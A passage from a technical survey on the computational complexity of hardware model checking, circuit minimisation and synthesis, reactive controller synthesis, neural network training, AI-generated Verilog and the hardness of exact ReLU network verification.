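On the half counter, IC3 first finds that 000 does not lead to 111, so it can add the clause (¬s₂ ∨ ¬s₁ ∨ ¬s₀) to F₁. If it removes ¬s₀ and then ¬s₁, the remaining clause, ¬s₂, still excludes 111 and is still true after one tick. IC3 can therefore add ¬s₂ to F₂ as well, which makes the two frames equal and completes the proof. For 64 bits, IC3 removes 63 literals in the same way and again keeps only the one for the top bit. If it removes the top bit's literal first, it needs more frames. *AutoPDR* (2026) outlines ABC's version of IC3, which lets users change the order in which it considers registers, add a second round of generalisation or skip generalisation.

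However, IC3 needs at least 2^n − 1 queries to find the counterexample in the full n-bit counter, because it goes back one tick per query. With three bits, only 110 leads to 111, only 101 leads to 110, and so on back to 000.

BDDs can handle the full counter. A program starts with a BDD that relates each state to the states reachable within one tick. It then computes the relations for two ticks, four, eight and so on, and n doublings cover all runs. For a counter, these relations involve only adding and comparing numbers, so their BDDs stay small if the variable order alternates the bits of the two states. For many other circuits, the BDDs become too large to store.

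An IC3 run that ends without a verdict still shows that the property holds for a limited number of ticks. *SecIC3* (2026) adapts IC3 to non-interference, a security property which requires that secret data not affect what an observer can see. After an hour on the FP_DIV design, the general-purpose model checker rIC3 had established the property for the first 62 ticks, and the adapted version for the first 103. On FP_MUL, the adapted version only raised the bound from 14 ticks to 15.

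### The hardware model checking competition

The Hardware Model Checking Competition compares current tools on public problems. In the October 2025 edition, each tool had one hour, 16 processor cores and 120 GB of memory per problem. In *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*, Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025) describe how they chose the problems. They started with a pool of 20,532, removed 5,412 that every participating tool solved within 10 seconds, and drew at random from the rest, with a cap on each family of related problems.

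| Track | Problems | Winner | Counterexamples | Proofs | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, bit level | 330 | rIC3 | 99 | 175 | 274 |
| Safety, word level | 330 | rIC3 | 97 | 170 | 267 |
| Safety, word level with arrays | 310 | Pono | 55 | 110 | 165 |
| Liveness, bit level | 264 | nuXmv | 107 | 113 | 220 |

Word-level problems keep multi-bit numbers intact, while bit-level problems split them into single bits. The two tracks with 330 problems use the same designs, one in each form. Arrays model memories, which are much harder for the tools to handle. A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, for example that every request receive an answer.

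Eighty-six of the 594 bit-level problems and 171 of the 640 word-level ones were not solved by any tool. These failure rates would be lower on a random sample of the whole pool, because the organisers had removed the easy problems.

On the bit-level safety track, an answer counted only if an independent program could confirm the tool's counterexample or proof. The runner-up, rIC3-multi, lost five of its 271 answers because they could not be confirmed. The organisers' report, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025), says that in 2024 rIC3 outperformed the previous leader, ABC, even though ABC did not produce such proofs.

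### Sequential equivalence

Two circuits with memory are equivalent if, from their initial states, they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. A miter reduces checking equivalence to a reachability problem, since the circuits are equivalent if no run makes the miter output 1.

When synthesis has changed only the logic between registers, every register in one design has a counterpart in the other. A program can then treat the registers' current values as extra inputs and their next values as extra outputs, and check equivalence as it would for circuits without memory. If all the outputs and next values match, the designs are equivalent.

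A mismatch doesn't prove that the circuits differ, because it may occur only in unreachable states. For example, the half counter and a version of it in which s₂ always becomes 0 both cycle through the same four states, but the check reports a difference at the unreachable state 100.

Retiming, a common optimisation, moves registers across gates to shorten the longest path between registers or reduce the number of registers. For example, one design stores inputs x and y in registers a and b and outputs a ∧ b. The retimed design stores x ∧ y in a single register c and outputs c. The registers no longer correspond one to one, but the inductive invariant c = a ∧ b proves the designs equivalent. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, note that checking such an invariant is coNP-complete, as is checking the equivalence of circuits without memory. If retiming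 was the only change, a program can reconstruct the invariant in polynomial time.

Other changes make the problem PSPACE-complete again. A designer might re-encode the 3-bit counter so that its registers hold s₂, s₂ XOR s₁ and s₁ XOR s₀, so only one register changes per tick. A verifier then has to find these relations. Seufert and Scholl cite a proof that an unknown number of alternating retiming and logic-rewriting steps already makes the problem PSPACE-complete.

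### Certified sweeping without unrolling

Sequential sweeping extends SAT sweeping to circuits with memory, using induction to prove that signals match. Suppose one design has registers u and v and outputs v:

u becomes x ∧ y ∧ z, v becomes u

The other has five registers and outputs p ∧ q:

a becomes x, b becomes y, c becomes z
p becomes a ∧ b, q becomes c

All registers start at 0. The statement v = p ∧ q is an invariant but not an inductive one, because its truth at the next tick depends on whether u = a ∧ b ∧ c. The two statements together are inductive. But no wire in the second design carries a ∧ b ∧ c, so a program that compares only existing signals never finds u = a ∧ b ∧ c. Seufert and Scholl's program, ic3-sim, adds the missing gate as a virtual signal that doesn't affect the design.

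The program works as follows.

1. It simulates both designs and guesses which signals agree, allowing for a delay of some ticks.
2. It runs IC3 on the miter while assuming the guesses. Assuming them only rules out some runs, so any counterexample that IC3 finds is real.
3. If IC3 finds no counterexample, the program checks whether each guess stays true after the next tick. If all do, the designs are equivalent.
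4. Otherwise it looks for clauses that rescue the doubtful guesses, drops those it cannot rescue and returns to step 2.

The program is complete because, if it drops every guess, it is left with ordinary IC3. When it proves equivalence, it outputs an inductive invariant as a certificate that an independent program can check.

A variant, ic3-sim-F, first moves all registers as far towards the outputs as possible, after which the registers of the two designs often match again. A bug in that step could hide a real difference between the designs, so the program undoes the moves one by one in the finished invariant, for example by replacing c with a ∧ b. This makes the certificate apply to the original designs.

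Seufert and Scholl tested 21 public designs with a one-hour limit. On versions changed only by retiming, ic3-sim-F proved every pair equivalent using a single thread, while rIC3 used 16 threads and failed on more than half. They also added three register stages to each input before retiming, and k-induction with simple-path constraints then solved none of the 21.

On designs with both retiming and rewritten logic, the new program's results are mixed compared with those of dprove, ABC's equivalence checker, though dprove gives no certificate. The new program solved the USB controller usb_funct in 203 seconds, while dprove failed on it. The new program failed on b18 and systemcaes, which dprove solved in about 20 seconds each. On b17, the new program took 1,295 seconds and dprove took 11.

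Seufert and Scholl also tested the tools on another 310 pairs, from a collection whose synthesis history they did not know. Both ic3-sim and dprove solved all 310, and ic3-sim took at most 20 seconds per pair. rIC3 solved 302 within ten minutes each. Across the experiments, checking a certificate took less than 10 seconds in all but three cases, and at most 450 seconds.

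## Finding a smallest circuit and building one from a specification

The methods described so far check an existing design. Synthesis starts from a specification and searches for a design that meets it, often the smallest one. The design must be correct on every input, so the search includes verification and is often harder than verification alone. The difficulty depends on the form of the specification, which may be a formula, a truth table, a list of examples or a rule about behaviour over time.

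### Shortening a formula

The size of a formula is the number of times variables appear in it. The formula (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z) has size 4, and the equivalent formula x ∧ (y ∨ z) has size 3. No equivalent formula is smaller, because the output depends on all three variables.

The minimum equivalent expression problem is to decide, given a formula F and a number k, whether some formula of size at most k is equivalent to F. It is in Σ₂ᵖ because the condition has the form "there exists a short formula that agrees with F on every input".

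The problem is at least as hard as deciding unsatisfiability. *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* (2011) gives a reduction that uses the unsatisfiable formula x ∧ ¬x, which has size 2. To decide whether a formula F is unsatisfiable, the reduction first evaluates F on every assignment that sets at most two variables to 1. For 100 variables, there are 5,051 such assignments. If one of them satisfies F, then F is satisfiable. Otherwise, F is unsatisfiable exactly when it has an equivalent formula of size at most 2.

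If F is unsatisfiable, x ∧ ¬x is such a formula. If F is satisfiable, no such formula exists. Suppose G were one, and take an assignment that satisfies F. Setting every variable that G doesn't mention to 0 leaves G's output at 1, so the new assignment also satisfies F. It sets at most two variables to 1, but the reduction has already checked every such assignment and found that none satisfies F.

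Buchfuhrer and Umans proved in *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008) that minimizing a Boolean formula is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under Turing reductions, which may query the target problem several times instead of just once. Garey and Johnson had listed the problem as open in their 1979 book on NP-completeness. The result also holds for formulas with any fixed number of alternating AND and OR layers, starting at three. Umans had proved the two-layer case in 1998. A thesis, *The complexity of formula minimization*, extends the result to three-level formulas whose third level consists of parity gates, for which efficient heuristics exist.

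A formula is a circuit in which each gate feeds at most one other gate. *Design Space Exploration as Quantified Satisfaction* (2019) restates the theorem this way for single-output circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. In a general circuit, several gates can use the same result. In the full adder from the section on multipliers, for example, the signal t = a XOR b feeds two gates, while a formula would have to include a XOR b twice.

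### Starting from a truth table

The Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) takes the full truth table of a function with n inputs and a number s, and asks whether a circuit with at most s gates computes the function. MCSP is in NP because a proposed circuit can be checked on all 2ⁿ inputs in time polynomial in the size of the table, which has 2ⁿ entries. For 20 inputs, the table has 1,048,576 entries, whereas a formula for the same function may have only a few dozen symbols. The table makes the problem easier in a formal sense, because running time is measured relative to the length of the input, but the search for a circuit may take just as long.

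Most functions need large circuits. In a circuit with 20 inputs and 30,000 two-input gates, each gate has fewer than 2^34 possible combinations of function and input wires, so there are fewer than 2^1,020,000 such circuits. There are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 inputs, so almost all of them need more than 30,000 gates, although the count doesn't identify any particular function that does.

No one knows whether MCSP is NP-complete. Jackman (2026), in *XOR-SE in PTIME*, calls this a major question that has been open for at least 75 years. Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026), in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, point to an obstacle that Kabanets and Cai found. If a standard kind of reduction proved MCSP NP-hard, it would also prove that some problem solvable in exponential time has no polynomial-size circuits, which researchers have been unable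 to show for decades. Roughly, the reduction would produce explicit hard functions by turning formulas known to be unsatisfiable into truth tables of functions known to need many gates.

A preprint that OpenAI published on 24 November 2026 may contain a rare example of an explicit hard function. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the proof shows that circuits need at least n(log n)^a gates, for some constant a > 0, to decide whether all items in a list are different. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that all earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only linearly. As of early December, specialists had not verified the proof. Even if it is correct, its bound is far below the superpolynomial bounds that an NP-hardness proof for MCSP would imply.

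### Examples, several outputs and missing entries

Small changes to the input make hardness much easier to prove. Suppose the instance is a list of examples, and the task is to find a smallest circuit that fits them. Cavalar and colleagues note that the known proof of NP-hardness for this version starts from set cover, the problem of covering all items with as few of the available sets as possible. A simple reduction of this kind uses the examples

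0000 → 0, 1100 → 1, 0110 → 1, 0011 → 1

For each of the last three examples, the circuit must read at least one variable that is 1 in that example. If it read neither x₁ nor x₂, for instance, it would give the same output on 1100 as on 0000. Reading x₂ and x₃ is enough, because the one-gate circuit x₂ ∨ x₃ fits the whole list. A circuit that depends on k variables needs at least k − 1 two-input gates, and an OR of k variables uses exactly that many. Finding a smallest circuit is therefore the same as finding the fewest variables that cover all the examples with output 1, an NP-complete problem.

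This reduction would take exponential time if it had to write out a full truth table, even one with "don't care" in every row not on the list. Hirahara (2022) nevertheless proved that the problem is NP-hard under randomised reductions when the input is a full truth table with don't-care entries. Such entries are common in practice because some input combinations never occur in the surrounding design. Ilango, Loff and Oliveira (2020) had already proved NP-hardness, also under randomised reductions, for functions with several outputs whose truth tables have no don't-care entries.

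| Instance | Smallest design sought | Known complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Formula | Σ₂ᵖ-complete under Turing reductions |
| Full truth table, one output | Circuit | In NP, NP-completeness open |
| Full truth table, several outputs | Circuit | NP-complete under randomised reductions |
| Truth table with don't-care entries | Circuit | NP-complete under randomised reductions |
| List of examples | Circuit | NP-complete |

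Several results give conditional evidence about the open row. Ilango (2023), in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, proves hardness when circuits may also consult a random function. Mazor and Pass (2024), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, rule out one route to a proof under cryptographic assumptions. They show that telling functions with small circuits from functions that need much larger ones is not NP-complete under Levin reductions, which also translate solutions between the two problems. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) show that a weaker kind of reduction can succeed where Levin reductions fail, by proving NP-hardness for a related problem, a gap version of Implicit MCSP, under assumptions from cryptography and proof complexity.

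Other results, including the hardness of finding a smallest formula from a truth table, depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Cavalar and colleagues assume a randomised form of it and study monotone circuits, which contain only AND and OR gates. Under this hypothesis, for any fixed c > 1, no algorithm running in N^(o(log N)) steps can distinguish lists of examples that some monotone formula of size n fits from lists that no monotone circuit of size n^c fits, where N is the total length of the list.

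If the algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 are correct, this assumption is false. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. Here a slightly weaker bound should still hold. The reduction turns a formula with n variables into a list of length N, where N is about 2^√n. If even randomised algorithms still need 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for 3-SAT, the list problem needs roughly N^((log N)^(1−2ε)) steps.

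A fast algorithm for MCSP would not necessarily build circuits either. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) stress in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that recognising whether a short description exists is a different task from finding one. For any NP-complete problem, an algorithm that decides whether a solution exists can be used to construct one, but nobody knows whether MCSP is NP-complete.

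### Exact synthesis of a full adder

Exact synthesis finds a smallest circuit and proves that no smaller one exists. The full adder from the section on multipliers uses five gates to turn three bits a, b and c into a sum bit and a carry bit. Exact synthesis can determine whether four gates would be enough if each gate may compute any function of two signals.

We can prove by hand that three gates are not enough. Some gate reads two of the inputs, say a and b. If no other gate read either of them, the outputs would depend only on that gate's single bit and c. But with c = 0, the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) require three different results, and one bit has only two values. So at least one of the two inputs, say b, feeds two or more gates. Fixing b at 0 makes those gates unnecessary, because each now depends on at most one signal. The remaining gates must still compute a XOR c and a AND c,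 which takes two gates, so the original circuit has at least four.

A program can test whether four gates are enough for a full adder by writing the question as a SAT formula. Both outputs of a full adder are 0 when all inputs are 0, so we can assume that every gate outputs 0 when both its inputs are 0. We can replace any gate that breaks this rule with its negation and adjust the later gates to match. Row 000 of the truth table is then automatically correct, so the formula only has to cover the other seven.

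| Variables for | 4 gates | 5 gates |
|---|---|---|
| The pair of signals each gate reads | 34 | 55 |
| The function each gate computes | 12 | 15 |
| The value of each gate in each row | 28 | 35 |
| The gate that drives each output | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 82 | 115 |

Let s(i,j,k) mean that gate i reads signals j and k, let v(i,t) be the value of signal i in row t, and let f(i,1,0) be gate i's output when its signals are 1 and 0. The formula contains clauses such as

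¬s(i,j,k) ∨ ¬v(j,t) ∨ v(k,t) ∨ ¬f(i,1,0) ∨ v(i,t)
¬s(i,j,k) ∨ ¬v(j,t) ∨ v(k,t) ∨ f(i,1,0) ∨ ¬v(i,t)

Together, these clauses make gate i follow its truth table whenever its input signals are 1 and 0. Similar clauses cover the other input combinations. Further clauses require each gate to read some pair of signals and the chosen output gates to match the sum and carry columns.

The formula is unsatisfiable with four gates and satisfiable with five, so five is the minimum. The familiar circuit is one solution. A program could also have tried every four-gate circuit. There are 2,700 ways to choose the pairs of signals and five possible functions for each gate, excluding constants and copies, which gives 1,687,500 circuits. With a fifth gate, the number rises to about 177 million.

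The formula also grows quickly. For ten inputs and 30 gates, it has about 70 million clauses of the kind shown above. The solver has to rule out the same circuit many times, because gates that don't depend on each other can appear in any order. Extra clauses that fix an order reduce this repetition, but exact synthesis remains practical only for small functions. Donald Knuth found the minimum number of gates for all 616,126 classes of five-input functions, and the hardest class needs 12.

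### Guess and check

For functions with many inputs, the formula can start with only some rows of the truth table. Counterexample-guided synthesis alternates between two programs. The synthesiser finds a design that is correct on a short list of inputs, and the verifier checks it on all inputs. If the design fails, the verifier adds a counterexample to the list and the synthesiser runs again.

Suppose the specification is circuit B from the section on equivalence checking, (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬(x ∧ y), and the synthesiser always proposes a smallest circuit that fits the list.

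| Round | Proposal | Counterexample (x, y) | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | x | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | ¬(x ∧ y) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 5 | x XOR y | none | |

The loop replaces four gates with one. If the synthesiser finds that no design of the permitted size fits the list, the loop ends with a proof that none meets the full specification.

With only two inputs, the loop ended up using every row. Functions with more inputs can need only a small fraction of their rows. A ten-gate circuit with 20 inputs has fewer than 2^14 options per gate, so there are fewer than 2^140 such circuits. If each counterexample eliminated half of the remaining circuits, 140 rounds would be enough, compared with 1,048,576 rows in the table. The learning algorithm in Agrawal and Thierauf's proof about renamed circuits obtains a similar guarantee by proposing majority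 votes of candidate circuits. An ordinary synthesiser picks any design that fits the rows seen so far, so it can need many more rounds.

Each round includes a full verification problem, which for circuits without memory is the coNP-complete equivalence check. The alternative is to give the entire question to a solver for quantified formulas, which accepts "there is" and "for all" directly. *Design Space Exploration as Quantified Satisfaction* does this to generate circuits from a stock of components.

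### Local rewriting

A chip may contain millions of gates, too many for a program to search for the smallest equivalent circuit, so the program improves small regions one at a time. It picks a region with, say, four inputs and one output, computes the region's truth table and finds its NPN class. Four-input functions have only 222 such classes, so the program can store a very small circuit for each in advance. It replaces the region if the stored circuit saves gates, allowing for gates that other parts of the design also use. It makes many passes, stopping when it finds nothing more to improve.

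For example, a region that computes (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z) with three gates becomes x ∧ (y ∨ z) with two. Each replacement preserves its region's function, so the whole design should keep its function too. The equivalence check afterwards guards against errors in the program, and it is often easy when the changes are local.

Local rewriting can miss very large savings. Suppose two chains of XOR gates compute the parity of the same 64 bits in very different orders, and a last XOR gate compares them. The output is always 0, so the smallest equivalent circuit has no gates. But a four-input region inside either chain computes the parity of four signals and already uses the minimum of three gates. A program that accepts only replacements that save gates can therefore leave all 127 gates in place. To remove them, it has to detect that the two chains are equivalent, which is difficult with SAT sweeping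 when the chains are shuffled but easy with BDDs.

Choosing larger regions yields more savings but takes more time. Engineers may not want the smallest circuit, since a design with more gates can have a shorter delay or use less power.

### Controllers from temporal specifications

The specifications so far describe one output for each input. A controller with memory has to behave correctly over time, and engineers can describe the required behaviour in linear temporal logic (LTL). This logic adds operators to Boolean formulas, including G for "at every tick from now on", F for "at some tick, now or later" and X for "at the next tick". An arbiter that shares a resource between two users might have the specification

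G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂)
G (r₁ → F g₁)
G (r₂ → F g₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are requests and g₁ and g₂ are grants. The arbiter must never grant both users access at once, and every request must eventually lead to a grant. A controller with one register meets the specification by granting access to each user in turn, even without reading the requests.

Synthesis treats the task as a game. At each tick the environment chooses the inputs, and the controller then chooses the outputs. The controller wins if the resulting infinite run meets the specification. A specification is realisable if the controller has a strategy that wins against every environment, which is a stronger condition than some run meeting the specification. For example, G (g ↔ X r) requires the output g at each tick to equal the input r at the next tick. Many runs satisfy it, but no controller can guarantee it, because the environment can always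 choose the opposite value for the next r.

The standard procedure translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine that reads the run and tracks what the formula still requires. It then solves the game on the automaton's states. The winning strategy is a controller that a program can turn into gates and registers. For a formula of length n, the automaton can have on the order of 2^(2^n) states.

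Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. LTL synthesis is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. Some problems in this class provably cannot be solved even in singly exponential time, so LTL synthesis has no polynomial-time algorithm. NP-hardness would rule out such an algorithm only under the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP.

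Engineers can avoid the worst case by restricting the specification. The GR(1) fragment, short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, allows rules about the initial state and single ticks, together with a condition of the form

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF b₁ ∧ … ∧ GF bₙ)

GF a means that a holds infinitely often. The a's are assumptions about the environment, and the b's are what the controller guarantees if those assumptions hold.

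The arbiter fits this form if we add a register pᵢ for each user that records whether a request is waiting. At each tick, pᵢ becomes (pᵢ ∨ rᵢ) ∧ ¬gᵢ, and the guarantees are GF ¬p₁ and GF ¬p₂. Suppose an extra input, busy, forbids any grant while it is 1. An environment that keeps busy at 1 forever would make the guarantees impossible, so the specification needs the assumption GF ¬busy. With this assumption, the controller wins by waiting until busy is 0, granting the first user access, and then doing the same for the second.

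To find such a strategy, a program starts from the states where p₁ is 0 and works backwards, collecting every state from which the controller can force the run to reach one of them. It does the same for p₂, discards any state from which the controller cannot keep alternating between the two goals, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of signals, and 30 signals allow about a billion states. GR(1) tools therefore often store sets of states as BDDs.

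Writing the assumptions takes care, because a controller can also meet the specification by making an assumption false. The controller here cannot do this, because only the environment controls `busy`.

Tool developers compare programs for this task at SYNTCOMP, the reactive synthesis competition. Strix had dominated its LTL tracks for years, but in 2024 SemML won the tracks for deciding realisability. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues describe the program in *SemML* (2025). Both programs solve a game on an automaton, and SemML uses machine learning to decide which parts of the game to explore first. A poor choice slows the program but cannot make the answer wrong, since the program still has to find a winning strategy for one side. In the tracks where tools must also produce a controller, a model checker tests the controller against the specification.

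### Training as synthesis

Training a neural network resembles finding a circuit whose specification is a list of inputs with their desired outputs. The layout of the network is fixed, and the unknowns are the weights and biases. The decision problem is whether some choice of weights and biases keeps the total error on the list below a given limit.

Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, proved that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete for ReLU networks. Their proof already works for networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer. As with the uncertain weights in the first section, the difficulty comes from multiplying unknowns. Take a network with one hidden unit:

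output = v · ReLU(wx + b) + d

If an example has x = 1 and the unit is on, the output is vw + vb + d, which contains products of unknowns. In a deeper network, each further layer multiplies the previous layer's unknown activations by more unknown weights. Wurm attributes the higher complexity to this multiplication rather than to the optimisation.

Bertschinger and colleagues also show that, for some lists of rational examples, only irrational weights give an optimal fit, so an exact optimum cannot be written as a list of fractions. These weights may be roots of polynomials of arbitrarily high degree.

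In 2018, Arora, Basu and colleagues gave an exact search algorithm for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It tries every way the hidden units can divide the examples into those that turn a unit on and those that leave it off. For each division, it solves a convex optimisation problem, in which every local optimum is a global one. With D examples, n inputs and k hidden units, there are up to about 2^k · D^(nk) cases, or about 10^63 for 1,000 examples, two inputs and ten hidden units. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that a search of this kind cannot work for networks with more than one output unless NP equals ∃ℝ.

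Ordinary training avoids solving the problem exactly. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and stops at weights that fit well but are not proven to be the best. Training also differs from circuit synthesis in purpose, because the user usually cares most about inputs outside the examples, and even a perfect fit to the examples guarantees nothing about those inputs.

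Minimisation can also start from a trained network. As in formula minimisation, the problem is to decide whether there is a smaller design that agrees with the original on all inputs. Wurm places this problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

### Hardware designs proposed by AI

A language model can serve as the synthesiser in a guess-and-check loop. The designs it proposes need not be correct, because the loop accepts only those that pass the verifier.

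AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps those that score well in automatic tests. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the agent removed unnecessary bits from an already highly optimised arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit of Google's TPU chips. Chip designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google planned to include it in an upcoming TPU. Synthesis tools used later in the design process had independently found the same simplification, so the agent's contribution was to make the change earlier, in the source code that engineers read and maintain.

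Writing a complete module from an English description is a broader task. VerilogEval, a benchmark introduced by Liu, Pinckney and colleagues in 2023, contains 156 problems in the hardware language Verilog. It simulates each answer and compares the outputs with those of a reference design. In a 2024 update, *Revisiting VerilogEval*, Pinckney and colleagues measured a pass rate of 63% for GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

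Such pass rates can include faulty designs. For example, a module that outputs the absolute value of a signed 32-bit number might be required to return the largest representable number when the true result does not fit, which happens only for the input −2^31. A design that omits this exception is right on all the other 4.3 billion inputs, and a million random tests have only about a 0.02% chance of exposing the error. Good test writers include such extreme values, but only the ones they think of. A miter of the design and a correct reference gives the SAT solver a small problem whose only solution is the missed input.

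*VeriThoughts* (2025), a dataset and benchmark for generated Verilog, uses formal verification to judge answers. If the tests are correct, every design that is equivalent to the reference also passes simulation, so the pass rate under formal equivalence cannot be higher than the pass rate under simulation. The gap depends on how thorough the tests are.

A lower rate doesn't always mean that more designs are wrong. An English description may not specify how many ticks a result should take or what the outputs should be before a reset. Two modules can both follow the description but differ on these points, so an equivalence check can reject a design that an engineer would accept. For modules with memory, the check can also run out of time, so a benchmark needs a rule for counting designs that get no verdict. Checking stated properties instead of full equivalence allows designs to differ, but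 someone has to write the properties, and the check misses any fault they don't cover.

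## Why exact verification of a ReLU network is hard

To verify a trained network, a user supplies its weights, a range for each input and a threshold for the output. The ranges form a box, and the verifier must determine whether the output stays at or below the threshold everywhere in the box.

Many specifications fit this form. Suppose a network gives an image one score for "cat" and one for "dog", and the image shows a cat. The user adds a final unit that subtracts the cat score from the dog score, lets every pixel vary by up to 2%, and sets the threshold to 0. If the output never exceeds 0, no such change to the image raises the dog score above the cat score. With ten classes, the user runs nine such checks, one for each wrong class.

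### Checking a claimed violation

The first section gave two kinds of short evidence for a violation. One is a list of which units are on, which leaves only a linear program to solve. The other is an input whose coordinates are fractions of moderate length. Such an input exists because, for any on-off pattern, the output is largest at a corner of the region where that pattern holds.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed in *Reluplex* that exact verification is NP-complete for deep ReLU networks. To show membership in NP, they guess a violating input, but they do not bound the number of digits that input might need. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange closed this gap in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* by guessing the states of the units instead.

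Their proof also shows that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU units is bounded, however many inputs the network has. With 20 units, a verifier has to solve at most 2^20 (about a million) linear programs. If every unit passes its weighted sum through unchanged, one linear program is enough, as Bollig notes in *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*.

### From a formula to a network

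To prove that verification is hard, we translate a 3-SAT formula into a network. The first section turned AND and NOT gates into ReLU units, but the resulting network was guaranteed to match the circuit only on inputs of 0 and 1. Inputs between 0 and 1 can produce violations that don't correspond to satisfying assignments. For example, a network might compute each of the contradictory clauses (x ∨ x ∨ x) and (¬x ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬x) as the sum of its three terms, capped at 1. At x = ½, both sums are 1.5 before the cap, so the network outputs 1, meaning true, for both clauses.

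Mojtaba Soltanalian avoids this problem in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* by using four ReLU units per clause. A term x has the value x, and a term ¬x has the value 1 − x. If the terms of a clause have the values u, v and w, the clause adds this amount to the network's output:

⅔ · ReLU(u − ½) + ⅔ · ReLU(v − ½) + ⅔ · ReLU(w − ½) − ReLU((u + v + w)/3 − ⅓)

| u, v, w | First three units add | Fourth unit subtracts | Clause adds in total |
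|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

A true clause adds 1/3, no matter how many of its terms are true, and a false clause adds nothing. At ½ the first three units output 0, but the fourth subtracts 1/6.

No other fractional input does better than an input of zeros and ones. To see why, let D be the sum of the distances from u, v and w to the nearest whole number, and let L be their average. The expression ⅔ · ReLU(u − ½) always equals a third of the difference between u and its distance to the nearest whole number. The whole clause therefore adds

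min(L, ⅓) − D/3

Rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the contribution of any clause. If the rounded input makes a clause true, the clause adds ⅓, and it cannot have added more before rounding. If the rounded input makes the clause false, all three terms rounded down to 0. Each term then equaled its distance from 0, so D/3 equaled L, and the clause added min(L, ⅓) − L, which is at most 0. After rounding, it adds 0. The largest output therefore occurs at an input of zeros and ones.

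For a formula with m clauses, the largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false. The output stays at or below (m − 1)/3 everywhere in the box exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast verifier could therefore be used to decide SAT quickly, so finding a violation is NP-complete and proving safety is coNP-complete.

For example, a formula can contain all eight clauses on x, y and z, one for each pattern of negations, from (x ∨ y ∨ z) to (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z). Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the largest output of the corresponding 32-ReLU network is 7/3. If we replace (x ∨ y ∨ z) with a second copy of another clause, the assignment 000 satisfies the whole formula and the largest output rises to 8/3. With the threshold at 7/3, a verifier must return "safe" for the original network and "unsafe" for the altered one.

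Soltanalian also built networks with 72 to 188 ReLU units from 18 random formulas and maximised their outputs with a general-purpose optimiser. The results matched (m − u)/3 up to rounding error.

### A second proof from graphs

The maximum cut problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Deciding whether some division cuts more than k edges is NP-complete.

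The corresponding network has one input per vertex, each between 0 and 1, and outputs the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. Each term takes two ReLU units, as in the distance network from the first section. If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of edges between the vertices at 0 and the vertices at 1.

Fractional inputs cannot give a larger output than the best division here either. If we pick a number t at random between 0 and 1 and put the vertices with inputs above t in one group and the rest in the other, we cut the edge between vertices i and j with probability |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The network's output is therefore the average number of edges cut, which cannot exceed the largest cut. For a triangle, the inputs (0, 1, 1) and (0, ½, 1) both give the maximum output of 2, so a fractional input can match the best division.

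In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) give each edge a weight, which may be negative, and ask whether any division cuts edges with a positive total weight. The network multiplies each distance by the weight of its edge. The averaging argument still applies, so the output can be positive only if some division has a positive total weight.

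Their version shows that shrinking the box does not make the worst case easier. Suppose a triangle has weight 3 on the edge between vertices 1 and 2, and weight −2 on the other two edges. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 3 − 2 = 1, and (0.001, 0, 0) gives 0.001. The network has no biases, so scaling its input by a positive number scales its output by the same amount. If any input violates "the output is at most 0", then so do inputs arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese, Grillo and Skutella add biases to move the centre to any point and the threshold to any value. Verification is therefore coNP-hard for every fixed threshold and every fixed kind of input set with some volume, including the tiny boxes around one image that robustness checks use.

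### How simple a hard network can be

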